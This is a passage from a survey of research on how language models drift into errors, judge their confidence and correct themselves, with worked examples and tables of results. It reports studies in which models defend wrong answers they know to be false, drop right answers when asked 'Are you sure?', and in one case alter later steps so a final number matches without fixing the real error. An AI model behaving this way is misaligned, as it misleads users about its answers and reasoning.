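Two experiments would show whether the failure comes from the model's earlier answers or from the user giving information in fragments. The first removes the model's earlier answers and leaves the user's messages unchanged. Performance should recover almost fully if the earlier answers cause the failure, and stay low if the fragments do. The second keeps the earlier answers and has the user restate everything at the end.

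The second experiment, from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, covered four tasks. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it got the information one piece per message, 76.6 when a final message restated every piece, and 90.9 when it got the same information without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Restating everything recovered about half of the loss, so scattering the information does seem to lower scores. The other half remained even though the final message was complete, which suggests that the earlier conversation also lowered them. This test can't show whether the harm came from the wrong answers in that conversation or just from the additional text.

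The two explanations fit together fairly well. A misread request can be the error locus, and reuse explains why the model doesn't drop its first reading when the missing details arrive. (Starting a new chat with all the details avoids both problems, and training can narrow the gap. Both belong to the question of restoration.)

### Committed and uncertain failures

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for the moment of settling within a single working-out. They used only the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. One of their signals is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

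H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If one token has all the probability, H is 0, and if two tokens have half each, H is about 0.69. Another signal is the gap between the two most likely tokens.

For each answer, Thoria and colleagues calculated the average and maximum of five such signals over the first 128 tokens, over longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the full text. They trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from these numbers whether the final answer was wrong, then compared predictions from the openings with predictions from the full text.

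In a pattern called committed failure, uncertainty in the opening of a model's response predicts errors better than uncertainty across the full text. One interpretation is that the model has already taken a wrong path, and the uncertainty in later tokens is just noise. The length of opening at which prediction works best is called the commitment point. In persistent uncertainty, prediction is best with the full text, which suggests that the model never firmly chose a path. Committed failure was clear in Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, and persistent uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics.

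The labels describe a model's failures across a whole benchmark, not individual answers. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, is labeled committed on competition mathematics and persistently uncertain on grade-school mathematics.

Thoria and colleagues tested 23 configurations, mostly pairings of a model with a benchmark, and report that their predictions held in 20. They held in all 14 committed cases and 6 of the 9 uncertain ones, and the other 3 were too close to call. The 14 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because a configuration counted as committed only if an opening had already predicted errors better than the full text. The best opening also beat the full text by an average of only 0.013 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the classifier picks out failures. So the evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is suggestive at best.

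The distinction matters for a popular way of checking answers, called self-consistency or majority voting. The model solves the same problem many times, and software keeps the most common answer. This works well if the wrong answers differ from each other. If a model is right in 40% of samples and the rest are spread over six wrong answers, the right answer will usually win the vote.

Majority voting works badly when a model keeps making the same mistake. If 30% of samples are right and the other 70% all give one wrong answer, the right answer wins a vote among 15 samples only about 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. The size of the majority also makes the wrong answer look well supported. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer even more likely to win, because the vote gets closer to always picking the model's most common answer.

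Thoria and colleagues expect voting to fail when a model commits to an answer early. But early commitment alone isn't enough to defeat a vote, because the model could commit to a different answer each time. They tested voting on only three models, one of which commits early, using graduate-level science questions. In all three, disagreement among 15 samples predicted wrong answers much better than the token signals did, at about 0.78 against 0.42 on the same scale. Voting can fail in the way they describe, but their experiment doesn't show that it often does.

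### What "confidently" can mean

When people say that a chatbot gave a wrong answer confidently, they sometimes mean only that it used no words like "probably", which is a matter of style. Researchers use at least three measures of confidence, and these can give different results for the same answer.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens as it writes them. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%". Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

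The coat example from the first section, where the wrong total is 68 and the right total is 66, shows how far apart they can be. The numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Confidence in 68 |
|---|---|
| Token probability, after the model has netted the percentages | 99% |
| Stated confidence, when the user asks | 80% |
| Agreement over ten new chats | 40% |
| Agreement over ten repeats in the old chat | 100% |

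Once the model has written 80 × 0.85, almost any continuation leads to 68. The 99% therefore measures how well the answer follows from the working, including its mistake. New chats show how often the model makes that mistake in the first place. If r stands for a possible working-out and a for an answer, then

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

The probability of an answer after a particular chain of reasoning, P(a | r), can be close to 0 or 1 for every chain, even when the answer's overall probability, P(a), is 0.4. If the model answers in a single token with no reasoning, the two probabilities are the same, and at a temperature of 1 the token's probability equals the expected share of sampled answers that agree with it.

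The last two rows differ only in what the model reads before it answers. Repeating the question in the old chat shows whether the model has settled on an answer, while asking it in new chats shows how the model answers without the earlier conversation. A study that reports high agreement should specify which method it used and at what temperature.

None of these numbers necessarily matches the chance of being right. A measure is calibrated if, at every confidence level, that share of answers is right, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A measure calibrated over thousands of ordinary questions may still be far off in a chat that already contains a mistake.

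### The effect of seeing its own first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how a first answer changes a model's later confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, either leaving the first answer in the context or replacing it with "xx". The second message contained advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

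The researchers measured confidence by the token probability of each option. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they first calibrated them with a temperature of 3.3, which turns a raw 98% into about 76%.

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in an average of 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave it no new evidence. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

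Several follow-up tests narrowed down the cause:

- When the message credited the visible answer to another model, the effect disappeared. The answer changed in 33.2% of cases when visible and 31.3% when hidden.
- When the cities were fictional and the context listed all their latitudes, the effect remained. It therefore can't be just that models trust their context over their memory.
- When the task was to pick the even number out of two and the visible "first answer" was always wrong, the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. It was clearly not just copying.

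Kumaran and colleagues also studied Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and report the same bias in GPT-4o and o1-preview. All of these models are now old.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the pigeonholing experiments, where a wrong answer did about as much damage when the user suggested it as when the assistant had apparently given it. One possible reason is that models defer to users more than to other models. A model may then adopt a user's wrong answer out of sycophancy, and stick to its own earlier answer out of a preference for consistency.

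The same model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If c is the confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy, the confidence after contrary advice should be

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the observer's confidence should fall to 0.63, and it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, a drop that large would lower confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice changed the model's confidence by almost exactly the ideal amount.

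Contrary advice changed the model's answer in 85.0% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% when the model could see it. Seeing the first answer thus partly offsets a model's oversensitivity to criticism, and the balance between these two effects may help explain why chatbots can seem sometimes stubborn and sometimes easily swayed.

When a question has only two options, telling the model that its adviser chose the other one gives it an answer to switch to. A directed correction is harder to use because the model has to find the new answer itself. When the first answer was hidden, higher initial confidence made the model less likely to switch, but research on feedback friction found that confidence doesn't predict which wrong answers resist correction.

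### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the most regular figures on unjustified confidence in the newest models. When it launched its factual-knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one. By late 2026, the best performer on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly, although the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

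The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which shows how often a model guesses wrong when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 79% of all questions correctly and has a rate of 50% is therefore wrong on 10.5% of them. A model that answers only 40% correctly but has a rate of 10% is wrong on 6%.

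The rates vary widely. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest, at 4%. In September 2026, before the switch to the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters.

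These figures measure how well a model recalls facts and how readily it leaves a question unanswered. They don't measure error drift, because each question stands alone, with no earlier mistake in the context. A model that rarely guesses at an obscure date might still answer too soon when a task is only half explained, or defend a wrong total it wrote ten messages ago.

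## Can a model find and fix its own mistake without help?

The easiest response to a doubtful answer is to ask the model to check it. In unaided self-correction, which papers usually call "intrinsic" self-correction, a model revises its answer with no outside information on whether or where it is wrong. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. The model gets no new facts, so any improvement has to come from the extra reasoning. The first answer stays in the context, where it can bias the new one towards the same mistake.

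### Early gains that depended on the answer key

In 2023, several groups reported that methods of this kind worked well. One method, RCI, raised accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that RCI and another well-known method, Reflexion, had used the correct answers during the test. The software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped asking for reviews once the answer was right, so a review could fix a wrong answer but had no chance to change a right one.

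Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with the key | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

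Without the answer key, every score fell. Even the gains with the key are weak evidence that the models can correct themselves. On a question with five options, a program that guesses among the options it hasn't tried yet will fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, guessing would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. It would raise GPT-4 to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached.

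The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, so a difference of one or two points is two to four questions. The fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is 13 questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and on GSM8K it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

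"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found a different flaw in the evidence for a third method, Self-Refine. The Self-Refine paper reported that review raised a model's score from 44 to 67 on a task that involved writing text with a given list of words. But the request for a review described the task more fully than the original request did. When the original request had better instructions, the model scored 81.8 on its first try, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

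One round of review takes three calls to the model. The same three calls could instead produce three separate answers for a majority vote. In a related test on GSM8K, such a vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

### A reply in 2024

By contrast, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that a model can benefit from reviewing its own answer if the temperature is zero and the prompt is worded neutrally.

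Temperature affects self-correction because the software samples the model's verdict on its own answer. Suppose the model gives the verdict "correct" a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 1, the software will draw "incorrect" one time in five, and the model may then replace a right answer. At a temperature near zero, the software will almost always draw "correct". A low temperature helps only if the model gives the right verdict the higher probability.

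Their example of a badly worded follow-up message uses a CommonSenseQA question about where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in other places, and when told to improve the answer, it switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked neutrally whether this was the most appropriate answer.

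The gains are tiny, though. In the best case, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.49%, or seven more right answers on a test of 1,221 questions. When the model first answered without reasoning, then reviewed its answer by reasoning before giving a verdict, accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. It got the same score by reasoning in its first answer, with no review. When it gave the review's verdict before reasoning, accuracy fell to 74.77%.

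These results show that a neutral review need not do much harm, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title. The two conditions also do not guarantee a gain. Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at a temperature of zero, with a message saying the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models still lost accuracy.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

Whether a review helps comes down to simple accounting. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

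accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Take a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, spoils 5% of its right answers and repairs 15% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy after review is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79. It repairs at three times the rate at which it spoils and still ends up worse, because it has four times as many right answers to spoil. For a gain, (1 − a)r must be greater than ah, so

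r > ah / (1 − a)

With these numbers, r must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.20. If the first accuracy were 95% and h stayed the same, r would have to exceed 0.95.

The formula comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, who call 1 − h the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". They measured both for 11 models by asking each question again. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B started at 71.0% accuracy, got 8.3% of its right answers wrong the second time, corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, and rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo got only 3.2% of its right answers wrong the second time, but because it started at 93.6%, it needed to correct about 47% of its wrong answers to break even. It corrected 23.9% and fell to 92.1%.

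Across the 11 models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 24 of 33 cases, usually by less than three points. These results are less negative than those from 2023. A likely reason is that the review message repeated the question, which doesn't suggest that the answer was bad.

The same group extended the formula to repeated reviews. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that h and r stay the same in every round and that the model reads only its latest answer. Accuracy then approaches a fixed level,

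r / (r + h)

wherever it started. With h = 0.05 and r = 0.15, the limit is 0.75. A model that starts at 80% drops to 79% after one review and about 77% after five, while one that starts at 60% rises to 63% after the first and keeps climbing. In tests with up to five rounds, real accuracy followed the predicted curve closely. If h is zero, the limit is 100%, which is why experiments that protect right answers with a key look so good.

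When a model has settled on a wrong answer, its accuracy before review, a, is close to zero. There are almost no right answers to spoil, so accuracy after review is about r, the share of wrong answers that review corrects. The user would lose only time by asking for a review, but can't tell that this is the situation without already suspecting the answer.

### Why reviews spoil right answers

Yang and colleagues (2024) also varied the review message for Llama 3 8B. The table shows the results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the model's first answers were right 62.3% of the time. The accuracies in the last two rows follow from the formula.

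| Review message | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Encourages confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
| Asks for errors | 45.4% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

The wording mostly changed how often the model gave a different answer, and h and r rose and fell together. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they put examples of good reviews in the prompt.

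Even a mild question can make a model abandon many correct answers. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) followed every answer on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, with the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama 3.1 8B overturned 58.8% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%. These figures imply that it also changed about 68% of its wrong answers. Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question corrects it, but the final accuracy was still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

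OpenAI's models did better, but GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, each still lost 4.9 points of accuracy. GPT-4o changed 11.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, and o1-preview changed 13.2%. The drop was largest in simulated household tasks, which take many steps. GPT-4o's success rate there fell from 35.1% to 14.2%, although this test had only 134 tasks.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the series of layers through which the Llama models process text. Researchers can estimate from each layer which answer the model favours at that point. In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced almost the same pattern across the layers. The question apparently acts like a denial, though it carries no information about the answer. This fits the oversensitivity to criticism that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma 3.

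The researchers also removed parts of the prompt one at a time to see which most influenced the final answer. The review message most often had the strongest influence when a model abandoned a right answer, while the original question had more influence when the model kept it. One of their remedies, based on this finding, was to repeat the question after the review message, which reduced the failures.

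Self-correction also depends on the answer format. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options and asked for up to five revisions. Without options, the answers improved quickly in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or got worse because the models began to replace right answers with wrong ones. When given options, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept the right ones but seldom corrected the wrong ones.

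In this experiment the models could see all their earlier attempts, as they would in an ordinary chat. The growing number of spoiled free-form answers suggests that h can change from round to round, although the formula for repeated reviews assumes it is constant. Choosing from a fixed list of options doesn't guarantee stable answers either. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA after a single review.

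### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

A low r can mean that a model can't correct an error, or that it can but doesn't. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong solution, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong solution, and the model continues from there. A model that fixes the error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge it needs.

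Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 28% when it is in the model's own reply, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The test items ranged from trivial sums to competition mathematics. In one trivial example, the model ended its turn after the wrong answer.

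Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In typical collections of example conversations, the median reply contains no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", whereas replies written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

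All the test items contain errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. It might well do so, as "Are you sure?" does. The planted errors may also differ from the ones models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

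The pigeonholing experiments found no comparable gap between errors from the user and errors from the assistant. In those experiments, the assistant's wrong answer was in an earlier turn, so the model began a new reply in both cases. In Tsui's test, the model has to correct itself partway through a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where in the conversation it appears. Position may matter more than authorship, in which case a blind spot of this size would mainly affect errors within a single reply.

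Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested three small models on their own mistakes. They gave the models requests like "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected the wrong answers, including Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept only the wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. Then they had the model continue from its wrong answer and counted how often it took the answer back.

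The best result was 25.8%, for Llama 3.1 8B, and the lowest was 1.5%, for Olmo 2 7B on a harder set of questions about celebrities' parents. When the models did retract an answer, it was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases. The 2023 snowballing study had already found that chatbots defend claims they reject when asked separately.

Yang and Jia then used other sets of questions to train a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones based on the models' internal states. On the new answers, the classifier was poor at predicting whether an answer was right but good at predicting whether the model would retract it. When a model answered, its internal state often contained the signal for "this is correct" even though the model had the facts to refute the answer.

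To test whether this signal causes the behavior, they changed it directly. Pushing the internal state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike, and pushing it towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. Part of the effect came from the models continuing to write after giving an answer. Without any push, Llama 3.1 8B ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases on the first set of questions, but it almost never did so after the push towards "incorrect". The extra text often included facts, such as a birthplace, that showed the answer was wrong.

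### Detecting, locating and correcting

To fix its own mistake, a model seems to need to detect that something is wrong, find the error and work out the right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these three abilities separately in three older models. Each model attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then worked on its own wrong solutions.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Corrected in one review | Corrected with its own hint about the location |
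|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more of its mistakes than it detected, so a model can correct a mistake without detecting it. It can do this by working through the problem again and reaching the right answer.

Li draws two stronger conclusions that the data don't support. The first, that better models are worse at correcting themselves because their mistakes are deeper, rests on 30 mistakes by DeepSeek. It corrected five of them, so its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. The second is that hints about a mistake's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected eight mistakes with a hint and five without. The detection test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored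 100%.

The hints did hurt the other two models, perhaps because the models wrote the hints themselves and often named the wrong step. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, show how hard it is to locate a mistake. They gave six models wrong solutions to math problems, sometimes along with a correct solution, and asked for the first incorrect step. The table shows how often some of the models named exactly that step.

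| Model | School problems | With the correct solution | Competition problems | With the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 24% | 40% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 22% | 29% |

Picking a step at random would be right 18% of the time on the school problems and 10% on the competition ones. The models could solve nearly all the school problems, but whether a model had solved a particular problem did little to predict whether it could locate the error in a solution to it. The models hadn't written these solutions, so their difficulty can't be explained by a failure to see errors in their own text. Gladys Tyen and colleagues had reported similar trouble with locating errors in 2024.

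Finding the error is hard partly because a correct solution may use different steps and variables from the wrong one. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the models first rewrite the wrong solution, changing only what was necessary to make it right. With this corrected version to compare against, Llama 3.1 405B found the error in 48% of the competition problems. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve math problems, which fell to 19% on the school problems. It often left the original error in place and changed later steps until the final number matched the correct answer.

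When the original mistake was a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to point to a much later step. In the coat example, that would be like objecting to the tax of 8 in the third reply instead of the way the percentages were netted. Correcting the later step would leave the original mistake in place.

The way a model lays out its reasoning may help it find its mistakes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that models located their errors more reliably when they wrote their reasoning one complete thought at a time than when they wrote ordinary running text. When told that their answer was wrong, models using this method improved by 15% to 31%. Without that information, the method did as well as or better than others that regenerate the whole answer. The large gains again come from a setting where models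 revise only wrong answers, so they can't change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Models that stop and start again

Reasoning models are the main evidence that language models can catch their own errors. Their reasoning contains many remarks like "wait, that's not right", and they had little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89% of the planted errors with thinking turned on.

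*First Try Matters* (2025) examined all the checks that eight reasoning models made after first reaching an answer in their working. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Those percentages are shares of all checks, so they don't show how good the models are at repairing mistakes. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90% of problems, and one check per problem repairs a fifth of the wrong answers. Corrective checks are then 2% of the total, although r is 0.2. The percentages also leave out errors that a model fixes before its first answer, and most of the useful backtracking may happen there. The study does show that the many checks after the first answer add little accuracy.

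Models without reasoning training can also recover, though rarely. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics and altered the models' internal states to push them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability but began writing about body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the push continued. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

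With interference, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all replies. In the four smaller models, the share of all replies with a better new attempt was below 1%. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised this share to 14.8% for the 70B model. Without interference, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies, so the restarts weren't just a stylistic habit.

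In a control experiment that comes closer to error drift, the researchers left the model's internal states alone and gave it an off-topic opening to continue. The model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded, so off-topic text alone can prompt a model to correct itself. But these rates probably don't apply to ordinary mistakes, because text about body positions in an answer about probability is much easier to notice than a wrong total that follows neatly from the line before it.

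McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction. It restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Tsui's training of the same model did improve its answers. The data and the tasks were different, so both results can be right, but the contrast is a reminder that a model can learn to write "wait" without getting better at whatever should come next. (Some newer methods use reinforcement learning to train the correction itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) names SCoRe as an example.)

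### How far the 2023 result still holds

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test. Newer models reviewed all their answers, right or wrong, at a temperature of zero. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose on every benchmark. The effect was largest on SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. On average, a review removed about 66% of the errors.

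The study reports how many wrong answers the models corrected and how many correct answers they made wrong, so we can calculate h and r. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy before → after | Spoiled (h) | Repaired (r) | r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 58% | 1% |
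| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH, free answers | 80.9% → 82.3% | 0.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% → 85.1% | 3.5% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE, multiple choice | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% | 16% | 14% |

On SAT, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the other tests, results varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched away from more than a third of its right answers on the BBEH multiple-choice questions, and its score fell slightly. The Gemini Pro models made small gains on the two multiple-choice tests, but these could be due to chance.

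Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate each BBEH task on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Reviews tended to help more on tasks that rated higher for ease of checking (a correlation of 0.65) and for reasoning (0.54). On tasks that rated low on both, such as recommending a film, reviews helped little or did harm. In the word game Codenames, where there is no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

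The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is no longer true in general. Newer models gain a great deal from a review when they can check the answer against explicit conditions. Huang and colleagues' explanation has lasted better, because the success of a review still depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Where checking is hard, even Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only about a point, though newer models may do better. Stav and colleagues didn't compare their reviews with a majority vote that uses the same number of calls, so asking the same question afresh may still be a better use of the money when answers are hard to check.

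## What kinds of correction are there, and when should a model believe one?

A correction from a user or a piece of software can help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but some corrections contain much more information than others. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests three levels of feedback: explaining how to fix the mistake, identifying the mistake, and saying only that the answer is wrong.

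### What each message tells the model

In the coat example, the price is 80, with a 25% discount and then a 10% tax on the reduced price. The model combined the two into a single 15% discount and wrote 68 instead of 66. The table lists some true messages the model might get next.

| Message | Directed correction? | What it rules out | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is wrong." | No | The total of 68 | Where the mistake is, what is wrong there, and the new total |
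| "Check how you combined the discount and the tax." | Yes | Nothing for certain, but it narrows the search to one step | What is wrong with that step, and the new total |
| "The tax applies to the reduced price." | Yes, with the reason | Any calculation that taxes the full 80 | The new total |
| "The test failed." | No | The total of 68 | The same as after "That is wrong" |
| "You have a reduced price of 60 and a tax of 8, but 10% of 60 is 6." | No | 60 and 8 both being right | Which of the two is wrong, and where it came from |
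| "The total is 66." | No | Every other total | Where the mistake was, and which later figures depend on it |

Telling a model "That is wrong" rules out only the answer it gave. This is enough to identify the right answer to a yes/no question, but if the question asked for a price, any other number is still possible.

"Check how you combined the discount and the tax" shows where the error is, but a model can redo that step and get 68 again. It might take 20 off to get 60, then add 10% of the original 80, which is 8. This repeats the mistake in a different form, because netting the percentages has the same effect as taxing the full price. "The tax applies to the reduced price" rules out that calculation. This fact was already in the question, but the correction identifies it as the one the model failed to use.

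A failed test has an advantage over a user's "that is wrong" because the model can rerun the test after each attempt. Some software also reports where a check failed. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models wrote proofs that a program checked step by step. The program's messages helped raise the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%, although the lower figure counts only first attempts. Some rejected steps applied a rule incorrectly, so the message pointed to the mistake itself. Others relied on a premise that didn't match an earlier conclusion, so the mistake could be in the premise or the conclusion.

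Giving the model the right answer fixes the total but not necessarily the method. If the user next asks about a coat that costs 120, a model that has only replaced 68 with 66 may net the percentages again and get 102 instead of 99. A similar problem arises in language teaching. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) discusses research in favor of helping learners rework a faulty sentence without immediately giving them the correct form. It also notes that it is hard to tell from a learner's immediate repair whether they have learned the form.

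### Hints that are hard to classify

Some directed corrections leave almost nothing to work out. "Take 25% off 80, then add 10% of the 60 you get" doesn't state the total, but anyone can calculate it from that sentence without seeing the original question. If an experiment uses a hint like this, a right answer afterwards shows only that the model can follow instructions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by checking whether the hint alone is enough to produce the answer. "The tax applies to the reduced price" is not enough, because it contains no prices or percentages.

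A prompt in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) is meant to set this limit in advance. It instructs a teacher model to state the key mistake, explain why it is wrong and briefly suggest a fix, without redoing the full solution. The limit works less well when the mistake is small. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a database command should delete only inactive users, but a faulty version deletes every user. Any useful suggested fix will more or less state the missing condition.

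A pointer can also be true but identify a later result of the mistake instead of the mistake itself. Suppose the user writes, "The tax can't be 8, because 10% of 60 is 6." The model could add 6 to 60 and get 66. But it could also change the tax to 6, keep 68 as the total and wrongly conclude that the reduced price was 62 instead of 60.

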